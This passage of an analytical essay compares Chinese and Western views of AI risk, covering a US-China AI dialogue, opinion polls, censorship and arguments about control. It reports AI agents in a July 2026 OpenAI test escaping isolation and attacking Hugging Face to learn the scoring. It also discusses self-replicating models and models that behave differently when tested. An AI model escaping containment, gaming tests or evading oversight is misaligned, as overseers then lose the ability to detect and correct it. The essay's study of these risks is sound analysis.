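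Zeng expects the usual method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail for a superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. He would rather have a superintelligence develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This is hard to reconcile with the official demand for control, because such a machine, like one that followed Confucian teachings, might refuse an order from the state. Zeng nonetheless recommends the government's Global AI Governance Initiative in the same interview.

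In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asks why a threat to everyone's survival has not united anyone. Dong argues that states and companies are competing to define the risk. In Dong's account, Americans emphasise existential danger from frontier models, which makes their own companies indispensable. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have regulatory experience, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

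This argument has some merit, but a warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it. Rivalry alone could also explain the lack of unity. Dong does not dismiss the danger and wants technical research and contingency planning to continue while different countries try different forms of governance. Such trials work only for risks that leave countries able to try again after a failure.

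### A dialogue with two names

Before 2026, China and the United States had agreed on very little about AI beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

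Xi's state visit to Washington later that month gave the dialogue a formal basis. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council in Beijing confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In otherwise nearly identical texts, both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

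The American name sounds far more ambitious than it is, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The Chinese name better describes what the dialogue covers. Still, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future sessions could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

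An incident channel could be valuable even if the US and Chinese governments agreed on nothing else. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only after control had been lost, and only if the government concerned knew about the escape and was willing to admit it.

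China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed practical ways to run the dialogue in October. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His wording is very close to Xi's. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting.

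Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that his government opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "reasonable rules" for safety, according to *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* on the Dutch site Nieuws.nl. The two views are compatible if the two governments make the rules themselves. But China wants the United Nations at the centre of rule-making, so they would still disagree about who should be in charge.

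The most specific result concerned weapons. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report of 20 November, Bessent says both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. They have not yet agreed on what counts as "major" or "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a thousand targets chosen by a machine would have little control over the decision despite being involved in it.

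Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and that the next chance to ease the dispute is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The new rules gave Beijing another reason to want chips that are 自主可控 (independent and controllable), since Washington could now cut off a Chinese laboratory's access to rented ones.

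## How far the optimism is real, and what explains it

When the Chinese government entered its AI dialogue with Washington, it faced much less visible public resistance to AI at home than the American government did. Pollsters also keep finding that people in China are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. But most poll questions are about products people already use, and nobody knows how freely people in China answer.

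### What the pollsters asked

The most widely quoted figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. It ran between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In China, 69 per cent of respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent across all 47 countries.

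The researchers randomly gave each person one of four descriptions to consider: generative AI, AI that helps doctors make diagnoses, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. They asked how the benefits and risks compared "for you personally". Many of the 69 per cent were therefore thinking about AI in medical diagnosis or in hiring and promotion. The figure also includes those who thought the benefits only slightly outweighed the risks.

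About a thousand people answered in each country, so chance could move a national figure by roughly three points, far less than the 34-point gap. Sampling bias is a bigger worry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people, although it adds that the differences between countries remained when Gillespie's team controlled for age and education. Even if a fifth of Chinese adults never went online and none of them thought the benefits were greater, the national figure would be about 55 per cent, still well above the American one.

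People can be optimistic and worried at the same time. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Chinese results by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that only 10 per cent of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Yet 67 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes, even though this was the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. Some 51 per cent had experienced or observed negative outcomes, and 63 per cent wanted regulation.

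The other famous comparison comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them excited. In China 84 per cent agreed and in the United States 38 per cent, according to Shopifreaks' *A Stanford study found 38% of Americans are excited about AI* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of an article about the Stanford report. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have included it in its own published reports, which makes the data harder for outsiders to check.

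Survey results about AI and jobs depend heavily on small differences in wording. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post (2026) reported a University College London survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, and about a third expected it to create more highly skilled work. But Gillespie's team found that China was one of only five countries where job loss was the top concern about AI, or tied for the top. Both results can be right, because Gillespie's team counted anyone who was at least moderately concerned, and people can expect AI to destroy jobs in general while feeling confident about finding one themselves.

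### Questions about extinction

None of these figures measures what people think about superintelligence. Gillespie's team listed thirteen possible harms, from hacking to unfair treatment, but not loss of control over the AI itself. Someone who likes using a free chatbot to plan holidays may be terrified of a machine that could outwit the government, or may never have thought about one.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on questions including the risk of human extinction within ten and fifty years. Comparable Chinese data is scarce. The closest equivalent is *Survey*, for which two Peking University researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at their own in April 2024. *Survey* notes that publicly accessible survey data on AI is relatively rare in China.

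About 80 per cent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. When the researchers asked them about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. These answers are the best available evidence that the optimism extends beyond today's products, at least among people who may build or regulate AI.

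But the students may still have taken the danger seriously, even though they ranked it last. Asked which problems with AI concerned them most, they put existential risk third, after surveillance and misinformation. About half expected AI eventually to become more intelligent than people. In the survey by Zeng and Sun, most participants saw strong AI as an existential risk. This is more consistent with the students' answers than it seems, because someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think that nuclear war is more likely to do it first.

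AI also ranks low among extinction risks in Britain. When pollsters there asked people to name three likely causes of extinction in the next century, only about 9 per cent mentioned AI, while 58 per cent mentioned climate change. The British question was open-ended and the Chinese students ranked a list, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that Chinese and Western views of AI may differ much less on extinction than on everyday products.

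The students also combined optimism with a strong wish for control. *Survey* reports that more than 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI and only 6 per cent did not. About 61 per cent thought that AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. However, these were students at China's two most prestigious universities, and they answered before DeepSeek released R1 and before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their tests.

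### Whether people would admit to being worried

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that outsiders should not mistake the quiet about AI in China for consent. Wang's main reasons are that censors remove material that conflicts with the state's aims, and that the government has dismantled the independent groups that could turn private worry into public pressure.

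In her examples, censors deleted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned of worse creative work. In 2019 the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway. When she later warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national internet identity system would extend the state's control over people's lives, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, witnesses saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera.

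In the United States, by contrast, unions campaign against automation, environmental groups oppose data centres, and parents sue over chatbots that they blame for their children's suicides. Chinese people complain online about fraud and lost jobs, but Wang says they have no independent unions, campaign groups or public-interest lawyers to take the complaints further. AI-enabled surveillance adds to the problem by making it easier for the state to see activists finding one another, communicating and acting together.

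Wang accepts that the authorities tolerate some criticism, especially of scams and job losses. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not lawfully fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his work, and people discussed the case widely.

Her argument is very convincing about protest. If nobody may organise a march, the absence of marches is no evidence of how many people would join one. Survey answers are different, because a person can give them in private and without organising anything. To explain the answers away, someone would have to show that many respondents lie or that censorship has changed what they sincerely believe.

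A simple sum shows how much lying it would take. Let *t* be the share of Chinese people who truly think the benefits outweigh the risks, and suppose they all say so. Let *x* be the share of everyone else who falsely give the same answer. Then:

0.69 = t + (1 − t)x, so x = (0.69 − t)/(1 − t)

If true support were 35 per cent, the same as in the United States, *x* would be 0.34/0.65, or about 52 per cent. More than half of the people without a favourable view would have to misreport their opinion. If true support were 50 per cent, that share would fall to 38 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *t*.

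Chinese people do seem to misreport their views at such rates on the most dangerous questions. Political scientists have studied this with list experiments, in which half of a sample sees a list of harmless statements and the other half sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person says only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages is the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has to admit to it. In one such study, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments. By the same formula, between two thirds and four fifths of those who did not support the Party had told the pollsters that they did.

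A question about medical software is much less dangerous to answer than one about the Party. Respondents in China also gave Gillespie's team many unflattering answers. Three quarters of employees admitted using AI at work in inappropriate ways, and 58 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Frightened people would be unlikely to name surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, but the students in Beijing did, even though they had handed over their WeChat names to receive a small payment. In a comment under *Survey*, one of the researchers recalled that the students they dealt with were casual and seemed mostly amused, though this is only an impression.

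People who fear superintelligence have even less reason to hide it. None of the censored articles in Wang's account is about machines escaping human control. Citizens who warn that AI must stay under control are also agreeing with President Xi Jinping, who has warned the Party's leaders that it must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), the report that The Star reprinted.

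The sum leaves out the effect of censorship on sincere opinions. If censors delete posts about a driverless car crash, a woman who never saw them may honestly say that the benefits of such cars outweigh the risks. She isn't concealing anything, so even a perfectly anonymous survey would count her as an optimist. How much this matters for superintelligence depends on whether the arguments about it reach Chinese readers.

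### What Chinese readers can find out

Many of those arguments do reach them. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, are largely about competition between states. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an imagined race between the United States and China that leads to superintelligence. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, surveys the dangers of powerful AI.

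Duff found 61 Chinese articles and posts about the four essays, and 85 per cent took no position for or against them. All four essays seem to be freely accessible in mainland China, and large technology and finance outlets covered them. Pieces about "AI 2027" and about Amodei's essay probably attracted more than a million readers each. Zhihu threads about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views, and one user on the site compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already gone over the cliff.

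The Chinese versions often leave out what the essays say about China. Only 43 per cent of the 61 pieces mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent among pieces on "AI 2027" and 18 per cent among those on Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a financial news company, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The WeChat account AI Era retold the timeline of "AI 2027" without any of the parts about China.

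Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the originals remain available and some Chinese pieces discuss the rivalry openly. He adds that their readers may also be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. The two motives are hard to separate, because an editor who wants to keep her job has a good reason to decide that geopolitics won't interest her readers.

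These omissions largely preserve the idea that people could lose control of a machine, but they remove much of the reason anyone would let it happen. In "AI 2027", developers keep using a system they have grounds to distrust because they fear the other side. Without the race, the developers look careless, and a reader may conclude that more careful engineers would be safe.

Duff hopes the coverage will make Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems while naive about the risk of losing control of them. His evidence shows that developers have access to these ideas, which is necessary for the coverage to have that effect. But neutral coverage does not mean agreement, and a million readers would be less than 0.1% of China's population. The audience for these pieces is also much more technical than the public that answers opinion polls.

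Chinese scholars can evidently publish very gloomy views of AI, even with state funding, provided that they do not go on to criticise the government. Shen Shoutao and Hu Daping (2025), in *AI 焦虑* ("AI anxiety"), write that society is accelerating towards the technological singularity. They compare the danger with atomic energy and say that it threatens people everywhere, whatever their social system. The National Social Science Fund and a provincial centre for the study of Xi Jinping's thought supported the work. Shen and Hu consider anxiety useful because it makes people reflect on what technology is doing to them. They conclude that technology can free people only once society has replaced private ownership, which agrees with the Party's own theory.

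Censorship therefore probably inflates the Chinese figures on everyday AI to some extent, by hiding accidents and making a few people cautious in their answers. It is a weaker explanation for calm about superintelligence, because people can read about that danger and are allowed to say they fear it.

### Control or connection

Bing Song traces Chinese calm about AI to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. The most direct experimental evidence on culture comes from *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), by Ge, Xu and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University. The paper draws on a theory in cultural psychology that distinguishes two models of the self. People with an "independent" model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to act on them, while people with an "interdependent" model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. The researchers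 expected people with an independent model to want control over AI and those with an interdependent model to want a connection with it.

In a pilot study, participants saw seven pictures, each with one arrow for a person's influence on the environment and another for the environment's influence on the person. They chose the balance they considered ideal, on a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62, which fitted the theory.

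In the main study, the team analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one imaginary future system, which might manage a home, monitor health, improve teamwork, teach, protect wildlife or detect errors in a factory. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the system did, and how important it was to feel connected to it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important").

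| Average answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preference for an active, autonomous AI (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 |

The cultural groups differed greatly over connection but only modestly over control. Cultural group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in answers about connection and 5 per cent of the variation in answers about control. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would care less about control than a randomly chosen European American about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese average still reflects a desire for control.

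The last row combines nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI. In one, about 76 per cent of the Chinese participants wanted the system to have autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of the European Americans. In another, just over half of the Chinese participants wanted it to interact with people "on terms made by AI", compared with 20 per cent of the European Americans. These answers should discourage anyone who hopes that Chinese users will insist on keeping machines subordinate. But the participants were imagining systems that run a house or count animals, and nobody asked them whether a superintelligence should set the terms.

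The samples were small and differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were younger, about 70 per cent of them were men, and they placed themselves higher on the income ladder. A third of the people recruited in China failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, but including them did not change the results. The main differences also remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The measures were new, and the team did not test whether stated preferences predict how people treat real systems.

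The African American group makes the study more informative than a comparison of two countries. African Americans live under the same government and in the same economy as European Americans, yet they cared more about connection, so national institutions alone cannot explain that difference. On control, however, the two American groups did not differ significantly, and both differed from the Chinese. This result bears most on the debate, but it could equally come from culture or from living in the United States or China. The researchers also did not measure anyone's attachment to Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas, so the experiment offers only indirect support for Song.

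### China's neighbours as a test

The optimism could come from old traditions, as Song proposes, from the memory of rapid growth, or from China's political institutions. These explanations can be compared by looking at places that share some of China's features. If the traditions produce the optimism, it should also be strong in Taiwan, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, which share much of the Confucian and Buddhist inheritance, and among people of Chinese descent elsewhere. Singapore should be especially close to China, since about three quarters of its citizens and permanent residents are ethnically Chinese.

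In Gillespie's survey, 49 per cent of people in South Korea are optimistic about AI, compared with 47 per cent in Singapore and 41 per cent in Japan. These figures are only slightly above the average of 38 per cent for advanced economies and at least 20 points below China's. Norway, at 45 per cent, has almost as many optimists as Singapore. Ipsos found more enthusiasm in Singapore, but it also found that Indonesia rivalled China for excitement. Most Indonesians are Muslims, so the *Book of Changes* is unlikely to explain their excitement about AI.

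Opinion also changes too quickly for tradition to explain most of it. Gillespie and colleagues had asked the same question in 17 countries in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2024 the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks had fallen from 71 to 44 per cent in Brazil and from 72 to 55 per cent in India. Tradition could still affect more stable attitudes, such as the wish for connection that Ge's team measured.

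The growth explanation fits the figures better in Asia. If people trust technology because they have seen it transform their lives, optimism should be highest where that happened recently. It should be lower in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, whose fastest growth ended a generation ago, and lower still in Japan, which has grown slowly since the early 1990s. The figures follow that order almost exactly: 69 per cent in China, 55 in India, 49 in South Korea, 47 in Singapore and 41 in Japan.

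The pattern does not hold outside Asia. Nigeria had the highest share of optimists of all, 74 per cent, although its income per head has fallen since the mid-2010s. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated, so the figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. Poland's result is harder to explain. Its economy has grown enormously since the end of communism, but only 42 per cent of Poles thought the benefits were greater. Optimism may depend on whether people credit technology for their prosperity, and many Poles might credit democracy or the European Union instead.

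People may also be judging AI by their own experience of it. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times that people in China already find it useful, while unemployment and greater inequality still feel remote. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and AI is built into the apps people use to choose restaurants and shoes.

Gillespie's results allow a rough check on this, because they show how China differs from other emerging economies:

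| Share of respondents (%) | China | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have experienced or observed benefits | 82 | 82 | 65 |
| Have experienced or observed harm | 51 | 46 | 40 |
| Are concerned about harm | 67 | 78 | 79 |
| Consider current safeguards sufficient | 69 | 55 | 37 |
| Think benefits outweigh risks | 69 | 50 | 38 |

People in China report no more benefits from AI than people in other emerging economies, and slightly more harm. Good experiences may help explain why emerging economies are more optimistic than advanced ones, but not why China is 19 points more optimistic than the emerging average. Chinese respondents differ in that they worry less about the harm and have more confidence in the safeguards.

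This favours an explanation based on political institutions. The state might make people confident that someone is managing the danger, or it might keep them from hearing that it is being managed badly. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. Their confidence may be sincere and even partly justified, given how strictly regulators screen chatbots, but they would be among the last to learn if it was misplaced.

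The two versions imply different results for Singapore. If confidence in the government matters most, Singaporeans should be fairly optimistic, because 81 per cent trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans. If censorship matters most, they should be much less optimistic than people in China, because Singapore restricts the press but does not control information nearly as tightly. Singapore's 47 per cent lies between the American and Chinese figures, which is consistent with both versions.

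Japan does not fit the first version well. Only 23 per cent of Japanese respondents considered the safeguards sufficient, compared with 29 per cent in the United States, yet a slightly larger share in Japan thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. Across individuals, confidence in the rules does correlate strongly with trust in AI (0.67), but Gillespie's team warns that its correlations do not establish causes. People who already like AI may assume that the rules are good. Chinese respondents may also have been less candid about safeguards than about benefits, since a question about safeguards comes closer to asking them to judge the government.

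Taiwan would be the most useful comparison, but neither Gillespie's team nor Ipsos surveyed it. It shares China's written classics and went through a similar industrial boom, but it has competitive elections, independent unions and a free press. If Taiwanese people were almost as optimistic as people in China, institutions would be a poor explanation. If they answered like Americans, the explanation from tradition would be hard to defend, though growth could still explain the difference, since Taiwan's boom may have ended too long ago to affect the answers.

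Studying Chinese emigrants could separate the causes further. Someone who left Guangdong for Canada in 1980 missed most of the boom, while someone who left in 2020 lived through it and then gained access to uncensored news. If tradition explains the optimism, the two should feel much the same about AI, and if growth does, the later migrant should be more hopeful. If institutions matter most, migrants' views should move towards those of other Canadians the longer they stay. People who emigrate are unusual, so researchers would need to compare them with relatives who stayed behind. None of these surveys reports the views of Chinese emigrants separately.

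## Where Chinese and Western arguments about control part

In an essay for Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke traces Western fear of AGI to a loss of faith in people's ability to steer, and Chinese calm to trust in society's ability to coordinate. Such comparisons are common, but many people don't fit them. Zeng Yi, for example, wants to slow AI development, while Donald Trump does not. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is computer code that people build, own and control, and Yuan Wei reached much the same conclusion from Marx's ideas.

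It is more useful to compare the arguments. They divide over four questions, and each answer has supporters in both China and the West.

| Question | One answer | Another answer | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will machines soon improve themselves without people? | Yes: Wu Yongming, Sam Altman | Doubtful: Chen Xiaoping, the American political scientist James Fearon | Two generations of a model built with no human help |
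| Would a more capable system resist correction? | Yes: Fang Binxing, Yoshua Bengio | No: Liu Haijun, Marc Andreessen | Stop orders in tests the system cannot recognise |
| Who has to keep control? | Humanity: Zeng Yi, Yoshua Bengio | One's own country first: Xi Jinping (on chips), Donald Trump | Partly a matter of values, but conflicting orders would show whom a system obeys |
| Can development be slowed? | Yes: Zeng Yi, Dario Amodei | No, or nobody should try: Zhou Hongyi, Donald Trump | A small agreement that both countries can inspect |

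### Machines that improve themselves

Most current figures come from companies measuring their own work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic, which he heads, said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. MiniMax had claimed about the same share in February. In September, Anthropic said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate the research share, and people still supervised the work.

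These figures are far from research without people. Suppose research is a sequence of tasks, and Claude could do its 26 per cent instantly while people took as long as before over the rest. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude's share were 90 per cent, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from handing over the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate.

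Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because coding agents do so much AI engineering, though they acknowledge serious doubts. Fearon and another American scholar, Paul Scharre, point out that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes the economy. That is a good reason to expect factories to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in software, which a laboratory can use the day it is finished.

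Chen Xiaoping's criterion helps explain which parts of AI research machines have taken over first. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, much as a Go program can check whether it has won. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking. If Chen is right that AI is reliable only at tasks people can close off, machines will speed up coding enormously, but people will still have to choose the research questions. A supporter of self-improvement could answer that a machine doesn't have to choose questions reliably if it has the resources to try thousands of bad ones.

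A laboratory could test this by letting an AI system design and train its successor with no human help, then letting the successor do the same with an equal amount of computing power. If the second improvement was larger than the first, or took much less time, Good's argument would look strong. If it was smaller, the explosion would be dying out. But the experiment would be most dangerous if it succeeded. Researchers could begin with small models in a sealed environment, but they would need to be sure it was secure.

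### Systems that resist correction

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents that it believed were isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, an American group that evaluates AI, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Gabriela Ramos (2026), in *阿莫代伊呼吁暂停AI开发的盲区* ("The blind spot in Amodei's call for a pause"), notes that agents had escaped before and that escapes had also happened at other laboratories.

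Liu Haijun asked why a machine would want to harm people. These agents were not hostile to Hugging Face, but information about the scoring could help them do well in the test. This fits the third premise of the argument for loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when doing so brings a reward.

The incident is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, that people could not correct a superior system. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what had happened. But it didn't find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Here sensing failed first, and a quieter attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

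Before the attack, evaluators in China and the West had reached fairly similar conclusions. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, said in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. In 2025 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could make working copies of themselves without human help. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models and found none that crossed its red lines, though some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception. A system that can copy itself is harder to shut down, but this ability does not show that it would try to avoid shutdown.

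Chinese commentators connected the incidents with the calls for a slowdown that followed. The Paper (2026) began its report, *三巨头齐踩刹车,AI扩张会减速吗* ("Three giants hit the brakes: will AI's expansion slow?"), with a series of agents overstepping their limits. Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, wrote in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI") that the danger of losing control was already pressing. He blamed American companies for accumulating chips faster than they could develop ways to control the results.

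That explanation makes the problem sound American. Yet Hu also boasts that Chinese models match the best American ones, or trail them by only three to six months. If so, agents in a Chinese laboratory may be able to do by the end of the year whatever agents in an American one could do in July.

Some Western writers have doubts too. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational, which resembles Zeng Yi's hope for a machine with moral intuition. Rendall and colleagues reply that a machine might recognise what is right and still not do it. They also say an AI system need not be conscious to be a threat.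 On this they disagree with Zhao Tingyang, who shares their fear of superintelligence, and with Zhai and Peng, who don't.

To settle the question, researchers should give systems tasks in which obeying a stop order means failing, and see whether more capable models obey less often. They would need many tests, because a system that obeys in all of 300 could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent (a common rule divides 3 by the number of tests). At that rate, it would refuse about 10,000 times in a million real tasks. The tests would also have to look like real use, since frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Anyone can run such tests on Chinese models with published weights, but outsiders need an American company's help to examine its closed models in the same depth.

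### Whose control it is

Chin and colleagues argue that a person or group is in control only if they can set and change goals, have a working control loop, have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and keep the parts of the system working towards compatible goals. People can therefore lack control even when a machine obeys them.

A factory might leak chemicals into a river, and a ministry might order the local AI assistant to tell residents that the water is safe. If the assistant obeys, the ministry meets all four conditions, because it chose the goal, can see what the assistant tells people, and can change the order at any time. A mother who asks whether her children can drink the water also has a goal, but the assistant gives her false information, so her control loop fails at the first step even though no system has escaped. An inspector who checked only whether the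 assistant obeyed the state would pass it. If the assistant ignored the order and told her the truth, it would fail that inspection but leave her more in control of her children's safety.

Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, seemed to have the ministry's kind of control in mind in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports his warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political, institutional and ideological security, as well as critical information infrastructure. He would consider AI no less dangerous if it obeyed those forces perfectly.

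Americans have had a similar dispute in public. The Fudan political scientist Chen Yun (2026), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the AI era"), describes how the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, asked the company to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump then ordered federal agencies to remove its technology. The dispute was over whether the company or the government would control what Claude could do, and neither claimed that the model had failed to follow instructions.

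Users want control as well. Hu says nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent nicknamed "the lobster" in China, installs it on a separate computer because they fear it might steal their bank passwords or do something they never imagined.

Humanity can lose control even if every machine obeys its owner. Chen Yun explains the "fallacy of composition" with the example of an open-air film. People near the front stand up for a better view, those behind climb on benches or push forward, and soon nobody can watch properly, even though each person did what seemed sensible. Similarly, two governments could each direct a perfectly obedient military AI and still end up in a war that neither wanted, because each had handed over more decisions to keep up with the other. China and the United States could reduce this risk by agreeing which decisions people must make and how much time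 they need to make them.

Evidence can show who controls an AI system but not who should. Testers could give a system conflicting orders from a user, its developer and a regulator, then publish which one it followed. A government that calls its AI "controllable" would make its claim clearer by publishing whose orders take precedence.

### Slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down in developing frontier AI. He wrote that progress had accelerated sharply over the summer, according to United Daily News' *狠踩大陸AI發展?* (2026) ("Stamping on mainland China's AI development?"). He predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

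Guancha (2026), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”,怎么都得扯上中国* ("Brakes or no brakes, AI always has to involve China"), sets out his three steps:

1. Companies accept safety evaluations by outsiders.
2. Leading AI companies in democracies coordinate and adopt common safety standards.
3. Governments with different political systems coordinate with one another, under strict verification.

In the meantime, Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He opposed the unauthorised distillation of American models by Chinese companies.

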